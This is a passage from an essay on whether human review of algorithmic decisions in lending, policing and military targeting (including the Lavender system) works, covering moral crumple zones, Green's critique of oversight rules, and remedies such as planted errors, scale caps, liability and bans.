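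Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, agrees that people can control a weapon by setting limits before they launch it, but thinks the tracking condition demands too much. In Wood's example, the owner of an office thermostat sets it to a temperature they find comfortable, but a visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill at that temperature. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason to turn up the heat. Wood argues that the owner still controls the thermostat and has failed to think of the colleague.

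On Wood's view, a commander who sets careless limits still controls the drone and has no excuse for what it does. That seems right when a court has to assign blame, but an official deciding whether to buy the drone needs the stricter standard, because a weapon that keeps searching after refugees enter its area may be under control in Wood's sense and still be unacceptable.

Wood also distinguishes between systems that extend a person's will and systems to which a person hands over the decision. A drone that hunts tanks within limits a commander chose carefully belongs to the first group, even though no one approves its strikes. A list of names seems to belong to the second group if officers approve every name without reading it.

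### The human who takes the blame

A human who can't control a machine can still be useful to the organisation that owns it, by taking the blame when something goes wrong. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the human operator nearest to an automated system protects the technology and the people who designed, sold or bought it.

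Crootof and colleagues describe a case from aviation. After two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the American regulator about the system, so the pilots' training materials did not explain it properly.

A rule that requires human approval can create many crumple zones. The loan officer's name is on every letter, so if a court later finds that the bank refused people unfairly, the bank can argue that the officer was free to change any of the forty decisions handled each morning. It can argue this even though it set the workload and bought the software.

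### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green, who ran the American lending experiments with Yiling Chen, believes that such rules mostly achieve this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the assumption, never properly examined, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green thinks the evidence shows they mostly can't. The policies then do damage, because an agency that would struggle to defend a faulty system can adopt it by promising that a human will check the results. If the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the human.

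Some evidence supports the second step. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. Adding a human may therefore make a decision more acceptable to the public even if the human doesn't improve it. The promise is also becoming more common. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes human review as the safeguard American policymakers are turning to by default, from the White House to state legislatures.

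Green's argument that oversight rules legitimise bad systems holds only if governments wouldn't have used those systems without the rules. Michigan's experience suggests that some would have, with no human involved at all. The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is also too sweeping, since the doctors who read spine X-rays nearly halved the AI's errors.

Green's proposal survives both objections. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification. This moves the burden of proof to the people who want the system. Even if oversight usually fails, each agency would have to show that its own works. Similarly, Laux and Ruschemeier would tie the EU's technical standards for AI to current research on automation bias.

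### What is the human there to do?

Most of the evidence so far concerns one role, correcting mistakes. Crootof and colleagues list eight others that lawmakers might want a human to fill. A person can take over when a system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, respect the dignity of the person it affects, answer for the outcome or slow the process down. Lawmakers might also want a human there for less noble reasons, such as to preserve a job, to link the user to the software or to show that the authorities have done something.

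A human who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to explain decisions must understand the machine's reasons but doesn't need the power to overrule it. One who is there to slow things down only needs to add delay, so requiring human approval for each trade would hamper high-speed traders even if nobody read the orders. Unless lawmakers specify which job they mean, it is impossible to tell whether the human is doing it.

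Dignity is the hardest to assess because accuracy tests are irrelevant to it. One argument is that treating someone as a set of data points is disrespectful even when the result is correct. Another comes from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, quoted by Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, who say that judgment in a democracy needs "role-reversibility". Software lacks this because, unlike a human judge, it could never be put on trial.

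If that is right, a society might reasonably accept somewhat more mistakes in exchange for human judges, and perhaps for human decisions about killing people. The argument gives no reason to slow down air defence against missiles, which have no dignity to respect. It applies less strongly to loans than to prison sentences, though a person refused a loan may still want someone to hear her side.

The critics can reply that a cursory approval doesn't respect human dignity either. Spending twenty seconds confirming that a target is male hardly shows respect for him. This is a sound objection to cursory approvals, and it means that dignity and accountability both require a human with enough time and information to consider the case. But it doesn't follow that the human must also be more accurate than the machine.

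Crootof and colleagues think the usual mistake is to list what humans and machines each do well, then assume that a combination will have the strengths of both. They want regulators to govern the whole system, as American railway rules do. Designers of automatic train controls must allow for the operator's limited memory and attention, give timely warnings, and keep the operator involved enough to follow what the train is doing. Companies must also record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with experience. A bank could do the same by recording the d and f it expects of its officers. Railways are an easier case, though, because crashes are easy to detect.

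### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The critics' fourth premise is that no practical rule can keep a machine from steering the human. The evidence against this premise is stronger for some remedies than for others. Some are supported by experiments, others are supported mainly by engineering experience or common sense, and a few work without improving anyone's judgment.

Making people judge before they see the machine's advice has the best support. In Green and Chen's experiments, it brought the accuracy of people's loan estimates closer to the algorithm's and reduced the racial bias they added when judging criminal defendants. But this approach doubles part of the work and can make people stick to their first answer, as the clinicians did.

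An organisation can avoid this clinging by collecting the human's and the machine's judgments separately and combining them afterwards, so that the human never sees the machine's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this improves accuracy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors that cancelled out.

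A simple version would send a case to a second person whenever the first person and the machine disagree. In Campagner and colleagues' seven data sets, this would have affected between a fifth and a third of cases. The method can't catch mistakes that the first person and the machine both make, which were about 5% of cases in the best studies and 20% in the worst. The first person also needs evidence besides the machine's output. An intelligence officer who knows nothing about a man except his Lavender score can't judge the case before seeing that score.

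Planted errors would measure d directly. Airports already use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then tells screeners whether they noticed them. A bank could likewise slip files with a known wrong recommendation into an officer's pile and withdraw them before any letter went out. This might also keep officers alert by making errors more common. If officers caught 30 of 100 planted errors, the true rate would probably lie between about 21% and 39%, so a bank would need to test whole teams to learn much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a related method, training on cases where the system is known to be wrong. Neither method seems to have had a proper trial in lending or targeting, and planting false targets in a live military system would be obviously dangerous.

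Overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, as Green has pointed out (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2025). A minimum review time addresses that problem, but there is little direct evidence that it works. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, one of which was to delay the suggestion. Together these reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants disliked the most effective designs. An officer can also wait out a timer without reviewing the case. Requiring reviewers to open a particular piece of evidence, such as a recent photograph of the target, is likely to do more than making them wait.

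Published override records can easily mislead. The loan officer in the worked example overrides 48 recommendations when the software is poor and about 26 when it is good, but these counts don't show that the review helped in one case and did harm in the other. Useful records would show how many overrides were right. For loans, that means learning what would have happened to people the bank refused, so the bank might have to approve a small random sample of them and see how many repay. Record-keeping also has to continue over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back, so a test in the first month would have been misleading.

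Limits on scale work differently, because they reduce harm even when d is zero:

total harm = number of decisions × share that are wrong × harm per mistake

A cap on the number of strikes reduces the first term, and a cap on the size of a trade reduces the last. Support for such limits comes from accidents and engineering practice. Knight Capital would have stopped its loss almost at once if it had enforced its own limit. Caps can also block correct decisions when the machine is right. They are most useful when they match the reviewers' capacity, so that a headquarters with fifty analysts can't approve more targets in a day than they can check.

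Making the institution liable is the natural answer to Elish's crumple zones, since the bank or the army chooses the software, the workload and the training. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But those students answered for their own work in a laboratory, so the experiment doesn't show whether fining a bank would lead it to give its officers more time or only to keep better paperwork. Liability also requires a victim who can sue, and although a refused applicant sometimes can, a family in a war zone almost never can.

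Outright bans on particular uses depend least on human attention. Examples are a rule that keeps address data out of credit scores and the Red Cross's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

Governments could extend this approach to decision support. For instance, a rule might forbid armies to nominate people for attack based on a machine-generated score. Such a rule would have covered Lavender, which a ban on autonomous decisions would not have done because a human approved each name. It would be hard to draft, because intelligence agencies have always drawn up lists from indirect clues, and an army could keep the score and call it something else. Outsiders would also struggle to verify compliance, but an investigator with access to the records could check whether the army used such a score, instead of having to reconstruct how carefully an officer considered each name.
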